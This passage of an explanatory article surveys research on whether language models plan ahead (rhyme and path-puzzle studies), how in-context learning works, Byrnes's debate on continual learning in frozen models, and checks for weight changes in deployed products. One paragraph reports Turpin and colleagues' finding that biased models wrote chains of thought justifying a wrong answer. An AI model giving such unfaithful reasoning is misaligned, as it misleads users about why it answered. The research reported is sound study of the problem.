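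This satisfies both conditions of the definition, over several words. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some features. They describe their examples as success cases, and say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model's weights are not public.

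Maar and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method on their 23 open models. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words and computed steering vectors as they had for the nouns. Gemma2 9B followed the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered the model towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too.

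To check whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had written those words to prepare for a rhyme with "brick", it should still choose a rhyming word more often than chance. All the models did. The lines written after steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" in models from 1 billion parameters upwards.

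### How far ahead models plan

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from the Qwen-3 models. They steered the models by changing rhyme features at the end of the first line, which made those with 8 and 14 billion parameters produce a new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is not far below these models' normal rhyming success rate of up to 60%, so there was forward planning. To test for backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original words did.

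Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked at which position a model keeps information about the rhyme. They tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word far better than a probe predicted ordinary text at a similar distance. They then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied vectors from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results over five such pairs, with vectors copied in every layer at once.

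| | New rhyme after copying at the rhyme word | New rhyme after copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Ma and Rui found that in this model the rhyme information moves there from the rhyme word at around layer 30 of 62, mostly through five attention heads (separate units within an attention layer). In the other models, a probe could find the rhyme at the line break, but changing the vectors there had almost no effect. Anyone relying on probes alone would have credited several models with a plan they don't use. Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, but Ma and Rui found the same pattern in the largest model of each family using steering vectors and far more data. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break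 had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B.

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate changes at the rhyme word from changes at the line break. In the lower layers, the vector at "fright" mostly represents the word itself, so replacing it with the vector for "fear" is close to editing the prompt. The rhyme will change even if the model computes nothing about rhyme until it has to produce the rhyming word, and only then uses the first line. A change at the line break is better evidence of planning, because a line break has no sound, so any information about rhyme there must come from the model's processing. The Claude result is stronger still because the features stood for particular words that the prompt didn't contain.

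The studies also agree on timing more than their conclusions suggest. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line with little planning. Features that signal the approaching end of the line then make the model look back for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which influence the text mainly near the end of the line. Their test with the deleted first line can't show whether the model planned a line from its first word or only over the last few words, as it might have with "sun and rain". Hanna and Ameisen also found some features that work over only a few words. When they boosted a feature for a word such as "night" in ordinary prose, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit it, such as "in the night", and larger models did this more often.

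Maar and colleagues call planning universal in the sense that every model did better than chance, but most of that planning may cover only a short phrase. Only the Claude study has good evidence that a model chose a particular word before beginning the line. Size seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does. All of these models are well behind the best systems of 2026.

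Turpin and colleagues biased models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote a chain of thought justifying it. Maar and colleagues see this as planning over longer distances. The answer seems to shape the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. But the bias came from the prompt, so the model may have been following the prompt directly, much as it can look back at a rhyme word.

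### A path-finding task that defeats next-token training

The best evidence for a planning failure comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan, who devised a task that is easy to describe and easy to solve backwards. Several paths lead out from a starting point without ever meeting, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 23, and there are three paths:

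- 7 → 12 → 31 → 60
- 7 → 45 → 8 → 23
- 7 → 90 → 54 → 2

The model receives these links as a shuffled list, with entries such as 8 → 23 and 7 → 90, followed by the start and the goal. The correct output is 7, 45, 8, 23. The only hard choice is the first step, from 7 to 45. Working back from the goal makes that choice simple, because only 8 leads to 23 and only 45 leads to 8.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the second-largest GPT-2 and a Mamba model on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. They trained each model until it fitted the training puzzles perfectly, then tested it on new puzzles of the same shape and size. With d paths to choose from, the models found the right one about one time in d, which is no better than guessing.

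Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to teacher forcing, which shows the model the earlier steps of the correct answer during training. When the model learns to predict 8, its input already includes 45, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 45. It can learn every step but the first this way, without using the goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. To confirm that the models used it, they set the first step at random. In almost all cases, the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

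Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the first step still gives it a training signal for planning. With five paths, guessing that step gives an average loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, and a correct prediction made with certainty would reduce the loss to zero. But to get the first step right, the model has to trace the whole path back from the goal internally, and a procedure with even one wrong operation does no better than guessing. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the right combination among 100,000, with no sign of progress until it did.

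Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models learned to write the path backwards, starting from the goal, even those trained from scratch could solve the task. The second change hid the correct answer from the model's input, so it had to predict every step from the puzzle alone. The models usually couldn't learn to do this at all, but they succeeded on some of the easier puzzles, where they learned the later steps before the earlier ones. The same architecture can therefore represent the solution, but ordinary next-token training fails to find it.

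This fault differs from accumulating errors because the model makes its mistake at the first step and then continues consistently from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no program added afterwards could recover a plan from such a model. On this task, a program could still reject any path that ends in the wrong place and make the model try another first step, though the program would then be doing the searching.

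The result shows that next-token training can fail to teach planning even with unlimited examples of correct plans, but not that it always fails. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information models hold about later tokens before they start to answer. For text generated from a formal grammar, the amount fell steadily with the distance to the later token. For a long path-finding task, it stayed comparatively high, even in a model trained only on the next token. This is evidence that the models hold the information, but not that they use it, so it doesn't meet the definition of planning above.

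It is also unclear how often ordinary text resembles the path puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a story might resemble it if the conflict comes first, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The writer has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such novels would learn to deduce the resolution from the preceding text and never learn to plan the backstory ahead of the conflict, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test. Their puzzle also requires the model to answer immediately. A reasoning model could write the path backwards in its chain of thought and then copy it out forwards, which avoids the hard first step.

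### Models that score whole texts

Some critics, including LeCun, prefer energy-based models, which give a single score to a complete answer instead of a probability to each token. Such a model seems better suited to planning because it scores the beginning of an answer together with its end. Blondel and colleagues describe an exact mapping between the two kinds of model, which some people might take as proof that next-token predictors can plan.

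The mapping follows from the chain rule. Suppose an energy-based model gives every complete text y a score R(y), which is the negative of its energy, and the probability of a text is proportional to e raised to the power R(y). In the dog example, we could choose scores so that these powers are 24 for "sat down", 36 in total for all other endings after "sat", 27 for "ran away", 3 in total for all other endings after "ran" and 10 for "slept". They add up to 100, so the probability that the first word is "sat" is (24 + 36)/100, or 0.6, as in the next-token model.

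In general, let V(c) be the logarithm of the sum of these powers over every complete text that begins with c. Then the probability of the next token t after the context c is

p(t | c) = e^(V(c + t) − V(c))

where c + t is the context with t added. V(c + t) depends on everything that could follow t, so an exact next-token predictor takes the whole future into account at every step. The mapping also works in reverse, because we can multiply the next-token probabilities and take the logarithm to get a score for the whole text. Reinforcement learning uses a similar equation, in which the value of an action includes the value of the situations it leads to.

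The mapping relates functions to each other, but it doesn't establish which functions a real model can compute or will learn. V sums over an enormous number of continuations, and there may be no quick way to compute it. In the path puzzle, for example, an energy-based model is easy to write because it only has to give a high score to any list of linked points that runs from the start to the goal. The equivalent next-token predictor has to work out at the first step which path reaches the goal. The mapping guarantees that this predictor exists, but the models in the experiment didn't learn it.

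Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same point about the chain rule, which they call a tempting defence of next-token prediction. The mapping isn't a reason to prefer energy-based models either, because a model that can recognise a good answer still has to search for one.

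## How to judge what a frozen model learns from its context

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could not learn to solve path puzzles from 200,000 training examples. Yet through in-context learning, a frozen language model can often learn a simpler task from a few examples in its prompt. Some people expect a frozen model to learn almost anything this way, as long as the material fits in the context window.

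### Learning a task or recognising it

In 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first wide demonstration of learning from context in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They tested the model on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. Some prompts only described the task, while others added worked examples, typically 10 to 100. GPT-3 answered about 34% of three-digit addition problems correctly without examples and about 80% with them. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones.

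Examples might help because the model works out how to do the task from them, or because it can already do the task and the examples show it which task the user wants. GPT-3's pretraining data presumably included a lot of addition, and Brown and colleagues left open how much the model learned anew from the prompt.

Later researchers gave models wrong examples to test whether they take something new from the prompt or only recognize a familiar task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Accuracy barely fell, so the models must have been using the examples mostly to identify the kind of text and answer to expect. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label. Small models mostly kept giving the usual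 answers, but the largest followed the reversed labels, so a rule found only in the prompt overrode an association stored in the weights. Recognition therefore explains part of the effect, but large models can also take something new from the prompt.

### Copying from earlier in the text

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a story mentions a character called Marta Quill once, and "Marta" and "Quill" are one token each. When "Marta" appears again, an attention head called an induction head attends to the earlier "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

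This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the lower layer adds a record of the previous token to the vector at each position, so the vector at "Quill" records that it came after "Marta". At the second "Marta", the induction head in the higher layer computes a query that matches this record, attends to "Quill" and copies it. The surname isn't stored in any weight. The same heads work on sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised.

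Induction heads formed within a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using context, which Olsson and colleagues measured by how much lower the prediction loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Models with a single layer can't form these heads, and they never showed this sudden improvement. In small attention-only models, removing the heads removed much of the effect, which is causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

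### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Copying can't explain a model's answer if that answer doesn't appear in the prompt. For example, if the prompt gives the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks which number goes with 3, the answer is 6, which isn't in the prompt.

An ordinary training program could fit a line y = wx to the pairs. It starts with a slope w of zero and measures the error as

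E(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²]

The gradient of E is (w·1 − 2)·1 + (w·2 − 4)·2. At w = 0, this is −2 − 8 = −10. The program then subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from w. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new slope is 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, and the prediction at x = 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

Attention can reach the same answer without changing any weight. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by von Oswald and colleagues, shows how to choose the weights of a linear attention layer so that its output equals the result of a gradient step. Linear attention is a simplified form of attention that leaves out the softmax. It multiplies the query by each key, multiplies the result by the corresponding value, and adds everything up. If the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, the query is 3 and the layer scales its output by 0.2, the output is

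0.2 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

Both calculations multiply and add the same numbers, but in a different order. The training program first combines the examples into a slope and then multiplies the slope by 3. The attention layer multiplies each example by 3 and then combines the results, so it never calculates a slope. Its weights only set the scaling by 0.2 and determine which numbers serve as keys, values and query. If the prompt had contained (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same weights would have given 15.

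The rate of 0.2 happens to hit the target exactly with the numbers in this example. With a rate of 0.1, the slope is 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. A second attention layer can carry out a second step, so the number of steps depends on the number of layers. Von Oswald and colleagues trained attention layers on a family of such problems, so training could find a step size that suited the family. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single step of gradient descent is the best way for one layer of linear attention to learn from the context.

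### From linear attention to real models

These results describe simplified models and problems where every example is a pair of numbers or vectors. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that practical transformers use softmax attention, and that the linear regression setting limits what the account can explain.

In the example, the products of the query and the keys are 3 and 6, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The output is then 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4, or about 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can never reach 6. Other components of a real transformer could make up the difference, but attention with softmax is no longer equivalent to a gradient step.

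*An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) summarises work showing that transformers can also implement several other standard methods of fitting data, including least squares and the Lasso, but it expresses doubt that plain self-attention suits in-context learning in general. Even if a transformer can implement a method, a model trained on ordinary text may not use it. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested this for gradient descent in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), comparing the effect of putting examples in the prompt with that of taking gradient steps on the same examples. In LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, the two changed the model's output in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis for real language models.

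Layers related to linear attention are now used in the models Kimi and Qwen3-Next, according to the blog post *Continual Learning and Memory (2)*. Such a layer keeps a running total of fixed size instead of storing every key and value. In the example, the total is 2·1 = 2 after the first pair and 2 + 4·2 = 10 after the second. Multiplying 10 by the query 3 and the rate 0.2 gives 6 again.

In the version those models use, the layer first computes what its store already returns for a key, then adds only a correction toward the new value. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the store. At a learning rate of 0.2, the pair (1, 2) raises the store from 0 to 0.4. The store then returns 0.8 for the key 2, which is 3.2 too low for the second pair, (2, 4), so the layer adds 0.2 × 2 × 3.2 = 1.28, bringing the store to 1.68. The prediction at 3 is therefore 5.04, and processing the pairs again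 would bring it closer to the correct value of 6.

The store acts as a weight and changes with every token, although the trained weights stay fixed. Unlike a full cache, it can lose old entries. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* that new entries overwrite old ones when their keys overlap. They call writing to the store "an online continual learning problem", even though the model is frozen in the usual sense.

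### What people mean by "learning"

Much of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says that learning is, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights. By that definition, GPT-3 learned nothing from its prompts, and the layer that keeps a running total learns nothing either. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as "the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence". This definition requires improvements to last but doesn't mention weights. A language model on its own still doesn't meet it, because in a second conversation it can't recall what the user explained in the first.

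A frozen model might meet the second definition as part of a larger system that saves notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* claims that context plus memory can substitute for weight updates "for most practical purposes", though its author presents this as a fairly confident opinion, not a test result.

Suppose an employee explains her company's rules for expense claims to a chatbot, and it applies them correctly for the rest of the conversation. Both camps agree that the model performs better because of what she wrote, that its weights are the same, and that the improvement will vanish when the program drops the text. Whether we call this learning doesn't change any prediction about what the model will do. The factual dispute is over how much a frozen model can improve this way, and whether enough text in its context could give it everything that changing its weights would.

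### Byrnes's case for a limit

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that it could not. His examples of what he calls "real" continual learning are AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself; a 2013 deep Q network, which learned Atari games; and the human brain over a lifetime. Each program has a rule that permanently changes its weights, and he thinks the brain works in broadly the same way.

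Byrnes argues that longer contexts and better notes address a smaller problem than continual learning. Notes can record information, such as a user's favourite colour, but real continual learning also produces new ways of thinking about a subject. It can take learners from nothing to expert level, with each new idea building on earlier ones, and let them discover things that nobody has demonstrated to them. A 15-year-old can't replace the next 20 years of training in her field with a good set of notes. If we sealed a group of brilliant people away for a hundred years, he expects that they would come out with entirely new sciences, and that frozen language models with very long contexts would not.

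Byrnes asks us to imagine a transformer that watches a deep Q network learn the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The transformer trains by predicting the network's next move, and then we freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes accepts that it may copy the moves it has seen. But he says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the original would, and end up playing better than anything in its training data. The original improved because millions of updates changed its weights, each building on the last. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those updates using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes its input. Byrnes accepts von Oswald and colleagues' result, but only as evidence that attention can imitate a few steps of this kind.

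This argument can't prove impossibility, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems imply that a suitable transformer could write out the network's weights as text and work through each update in text too. Byrnes allows for this but considers it unrealistic. The arithmetic supports his view, since writing out a million weights after each of a million updates would take at least a trillion tokens. For this to be practical, the transformer would need a much shorter way of recording what it had learned.

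His other argument is a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. A language model is trained on text without any linear algebra or anything derived from it, then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

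His reason is that the ideas depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is, and explaining matrices takes further ideas. Information only moves up through a model's layers, so in each forward pass the model must build all of these ideas, starting with the most basic, before it can produce a useful token. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, and sentences that were gibberish in the first week would be clear in the fourth.

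Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run this experiment, but offered indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, some people doing very original work say that models fall back on familiar concepts, and models do worse on unusual private software projects with many interlocking parts. None of this evidence is strong. For example, a company would want knowledge in the weights even if a textbook in the context worked perfectly, because processing the textbook for every request would be slow and expensive.

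### The replies

A commenter named Alex wrote the longest reply. He agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought models built the same way might eventually pass it.

Alex's main objection was that the model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass, because writing tokens lifts the limit on dependent steps. A model that has worked out something about matrices can write a short explanation, and its later passes can start from that instead of the original page.

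He added that cached activations can serve the same function as changed weights. After the model has processed its own explanation, the keys and values at the final full stop may hold a rich summary of the idea, which the model can use for every later token. For predicting the next token, he said, an updated weight and an updated cache differ little in principle.

The mathematics supports him to some extent. Let a be the vector that would reach some component of the model without the context, and a + d the vector that reaches it with the context. If the component begins by multiplying its input by weights W, then

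W(a + d) = W′a, where W′ = W + (Wd)aᵀ/(aᵀa)

The context therefore has exactly the same effect on this multiplication as some change in the weights. For example, if W is 3, a is 2 and d is 1, then W′ is 4.5, because 3 × (2 + 1) and 4.5 × 2 both equal 9. But W′ depends on a and d, so it differs from one position to the next. The identity also holds whether the context helps or misleads the model, so it does not show that the effect is useful.

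Alex also argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to learn this way even if pretraining doesn't. Over long tasks, it would reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own lower layers, and for trying several analogies and replacing any that don't help. He granted that this might be messy and very inefficient, but said that people took a long time to develop linear algebra too. He added that a model might not need to learn a field that deep to do most AI research, because it has already learned the relevant fields in pretraining.

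Byrnes replied that written notes don't solve the problem, because the model reads them with "fresh eyes" on every pass. He treats the textbooks plus the model's notes as one longer textbook. The weights haven't changed, so if the model couldn't understand the original in one pass, he doesn't see why it could understand the longer version. The textbooks presumably contain good explanations already. A student's notes help her because she was learning while she wrote them. If she could send them back in time to herself before the course began, she would still have to study for weeks.

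"Fresh eyes" is partly misleading, because with the cache the model doesn't have to process the whole textbook again for each token. But the cache doesn't remove the limit on depth. Suppose a model has 34 layers and needs five of them to understand each idea in a chain, once the previous idea is in place. The sixth idea would be ready at layer 30. Later tokens could look it up only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves too few layers to build a seventh idea on it. If so, Byrnes is right that a longer cache alone doesn't help.

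Writing may help if it can turn a deep idea into a shallow one. A vector is an eigenvector of a matrix if multiplying it by the matrix only stretches it, shrinks it or reverses its direction. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the vector (1, 1), the model could write: "Multiply 2 by 1 and 1 by 1 and add, which gives 3. The second row also gives 3. The result is 3 times the vector, so the vector is an eigenvector." Following this recipe takes only arithmetic, which the model already knows. Byrnes would object that following a recipe is different from understanding, and that progress in the field requires knowing which recipe to try. But a model that had written and tested many recipes might choose among them fairly well.

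Byrnes and Alex ended up disagreeing about whether any text could explain such an idea to a newcomer within one forward pass. Byrnes thinks no such text exists for eigenvectors. Alex thinks one might exist for a future model trained to write for itself, though he said the exchange had made him slightly less confident. Neither offered a way to estimate how many layers an idea requires, so the argument about serial steps doesn't settle their disagreement.

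Another commenter objected that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out today's models completing eight-hour programming tasks, which require learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that this isn't learning for a model trained on billions of lines of code, since it only combines existing knowledge in new ways. He may be right, but he can explain any success on an ordinary task this way, so testing his claim requires something that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

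### Can a model learn how to learn by watching?

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind tried something close to the Breakout experiment, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning agents as the agents improved at simple tasks, such as finding a hidden square in a dark room, with a different square for each agent. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from long stretches of these records, covering many attempts. When they froze the transformer and gave it a room with a new hidden square, its score rose from one attempt to the next.

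Laskin and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned the process of improvement itself. The critics object that the new tasks were too similar to the old ones. In the dark room, a model can do well by wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same place. Its score would rise over several attempts even if it had learned only this one strategy from the recordings. It would still be using experience, since it has to discover where the reward is, but it wouldn't be inventing strategies as AlphaZero does.

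Byrnes proposed telling the difference by cutting off the recordings well before the teacher has become good at the task, training the transformer on what remains, and checking whether its play surpasses anything in the recordings. He knew of no paper that had reported this result.

The commenter glazgogabgolab offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample because one of its graphs shows the student scoring far above its teacher. Byrnes suspected that the graph showed only the beginning of the teacher's training and that the student had been trained on the teacher's later, better play. After looking again, the commenter agreed, because the student's training data must have come from a run about eight times longer than the part shown. OmniRL is better evidence of general in-context learning, because it was trained on automatically generated tasks and then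 adapted to tasks of a different kind, but it did not beat good agents trained specifically for those tasks.

One reader also built a toy version of the experiment, training a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the reader reported that the frozen network kept learning until step 100. The rule needs only a count and an average for each machine, which the network's activations can easily hold. Byrnes's argument is about learners with millions of changing weights, and nobody in the discussion could point to a clear success with one of those.

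### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests whether a model can learn to translate it from a grammar book in its context. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the book, a word list and some extra translated sentences, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

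*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) then tested which part of the book had helped. Almost all of the benefit came from the example translations and very little from the explanations of grammar. So a frozen model can gain a useful skill that its pretraining can hardly have supplied, but it gained this one mainly from examples, and Byrnes's claim is about understanding explanations. Kalamang was also less foreign to the model than linear algebra would be in Byrnes's experiment, because pretraining on other languages had already taught it concepts such as verbs.

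### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can keep a whole field out of a model's knowledge by training it only on text written before the field existed. Asking a modern model to forget the field is no substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that modern models given suitable prompts did not produce convincing period writing. It also describes GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. That model is free of later ideas, but its writing is less fluent than authentic sources.

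*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the closest published test to Byrnes's experiment. Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The researchers tested models of this kind, in several sizes, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each prompt included a few Python programs as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and the researchers counted the problems it solved at least once.

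The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, which includes a lot of code, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoding function by copying it and changing a plus sign to a minus.

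Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied with occasional random changes might also produce a single changed sign in 100 attempts. The results fit Byrnes's prediction better than they fit the hope that a model can learn a new field from its context. They are only weak evidence for his prediction, though, because the model was given a few sample programs rather than a textbook. A community-made version of talkie, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, couldn't fit a textbook in its context window, which holds only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words.

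In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which has a context window four times as long, enough for a chapter. They tested its general abilities and whether it knew of later events, but not whether it could learn a new subject. Neither model would suit the linear algebra experiment anyway, because Arthur Cayley published his theory of matrices in the Royal Society's journal in 1858, and TypewriterLM's training text includes 70 million tokens of Royal Society papers.

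An earlier cutoff would help only if the training data contained no later text, but such text gets in through wrong dates, modern introductions and library stamps. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current version has learned some details about the United Nations. Researchers usually check a cutoff by measuring the probability a model assigns to accounts of later events. Luo and colleagues tested 2,344 events this way and found that models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities changed comparatively little.

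A model that finds later events harder to predict may still have read about them. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, tested models on histories written after 1840 that describe events year by year. Its own model found the later years harder to predict, as expected, but so did other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained the history used in the test.

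Old-text models are also weak. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, Luo and colleagues report 43% for TypewriterLM and 56% for talkie, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. If an old-text model failed to learn linear algebra from a textbook, we couldn't tell whether frozen weights or poor general ability caused the failure.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the linear algebra experiment since Byrnes proposed it. A better version would remove linear algebra from a large modern collection of text, then train a model on the rest with a context window long enough for several textbooks. A comparison model, starting from the same weights, would train on the textbooks instead of reading them in its context. If only the comparison model could answer new questions, the result would support Byrnes. If both failed, the model was probably too weak for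 the test. Byrnes and Alex both expected the models of early 2026 to fail, so another failure by a model of that generation would not decide between them, but a success would refute Byrnes.

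## How to tell whether a deployed system changes its weights, and what that adds

Byrnes's argument applies only to models whose weights stay frozen, and a product's users can't see whether the weights have changed. If a company's coding assistant makes fewer mistakes in June than in March, it may have better notes to work from, or its weights may have changed.

### Four ways a product can improve with use

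The simplest way is through text in the conversation, as when the employee in the earlier example explains her company's expense rules.

A product can also save notes and add them to the context of later conversations. Claude's memory works this way, according to the news site Transformer, storing information from chats in a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, also gives the model saved text.

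Developers can train a new release on records of past use. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had settings that let users of their consumer products choose whether to allow training on their conversations. Any improvement from that training comes with a later model and reaches all its users at once.

A training program can change the weights while the product is in use, either for everyone or for one customer. As far as is publicly known, no leading assistant did this with ordinary conversations in 2026. Telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as Transformer points out. Google lets business customers train small additions to its Gemini models, but they have to start that training as a separate job.

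Earlier researchers on continual learning assumed that a system improves during a training stage and stores the improvement in its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses the term more broadly to include saved notes and skills. It classifies each method by when the improvement happens, where the system stores it and what drives the change.

### Three checks

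The easiest check is to clear the text and test again. Suppose the employee invents a rule that nobody could guess, such as "taxi claims need the driver's first name". She teaches it to the assistant, opens a new conversation and submits a taxi claim. If the assistant applies the rule, the system stored it outside the first conversation. She then deletes the saved memory and tries again in another new conversation. If the assistant still applies the rule, either the weights have changed or the deletion didn't work.

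To test a skill, she would need many attempts before and after the teaching, since a rise from 12 successes in 20 to 15 in 20 could easily be chance. She should also test an account that never received the teaching. If that account improves by the same amount, the likely cause is a new release or another change made for all users.

The second check compares next-token probabilities for the same prompt on different dates, with nothing else in the context. Suppose that in March, over many runs, the model gives "Berlin" a probability between 0.962 and 0.965 after "The capital of Germany is". If the range in April is 0.940 to 0.943, rounding noise is an unlikely explanation. The cause may be a change in the weights, the developer's hidden instructions or the precision of the arithmetic. Matching results on a few prompts don't prove that the weights are the same, because an update about expense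 claims might barely affect questions about Germany. The prompts should therefore include some about whatever the system may have learned.

Anyone who holds the model's files can check whether the weights have changed by comparing checksums over time. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight will almost certainly change it. The comparison has to cover any small add-on files and the copy of the weights in the computer's working memory, since a program can change that copy without changing the stored file. Customers of an online service can only compare version names, which works if the maker never changes the weights without changing the name.

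| Where the improvement is | In a new conversation | After deleting saved memory too | Probabilities on a fixed prompt, empty context | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | Gone | Gone | Same | Same |
| Saved notes | Still there | Gone | Same | Same |
| New release | Still there | Still there | Different for all its users | Different |
| Weights updated in use and kept | Still there | Still there | Different, perhaps for one customer only | Different if it covers add-on files |
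| Weights updated in use, then reset | Gone | Gone | Same | Different only in working memory, before the reset |

### How a program updates weights during use

Systems that learn in use update their weights with the same basic gradient step as in pretraining. They differ in which weights they change and where the loss comes from.

Changing every weight is expensive, and a separate copy of a large model for every customer would take a lot of storage. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses

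W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. A model usually has one such pair of matrices for each of many layers, and these pairs make up an adapter. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

The loss can come from reinforcement learning on the system's own attempts. In GRPO, the system attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's score with the average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Successful attempts are 0.75 above it and failed ones 0.25 below, so the update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, and the system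 learns nothing from those attempts.

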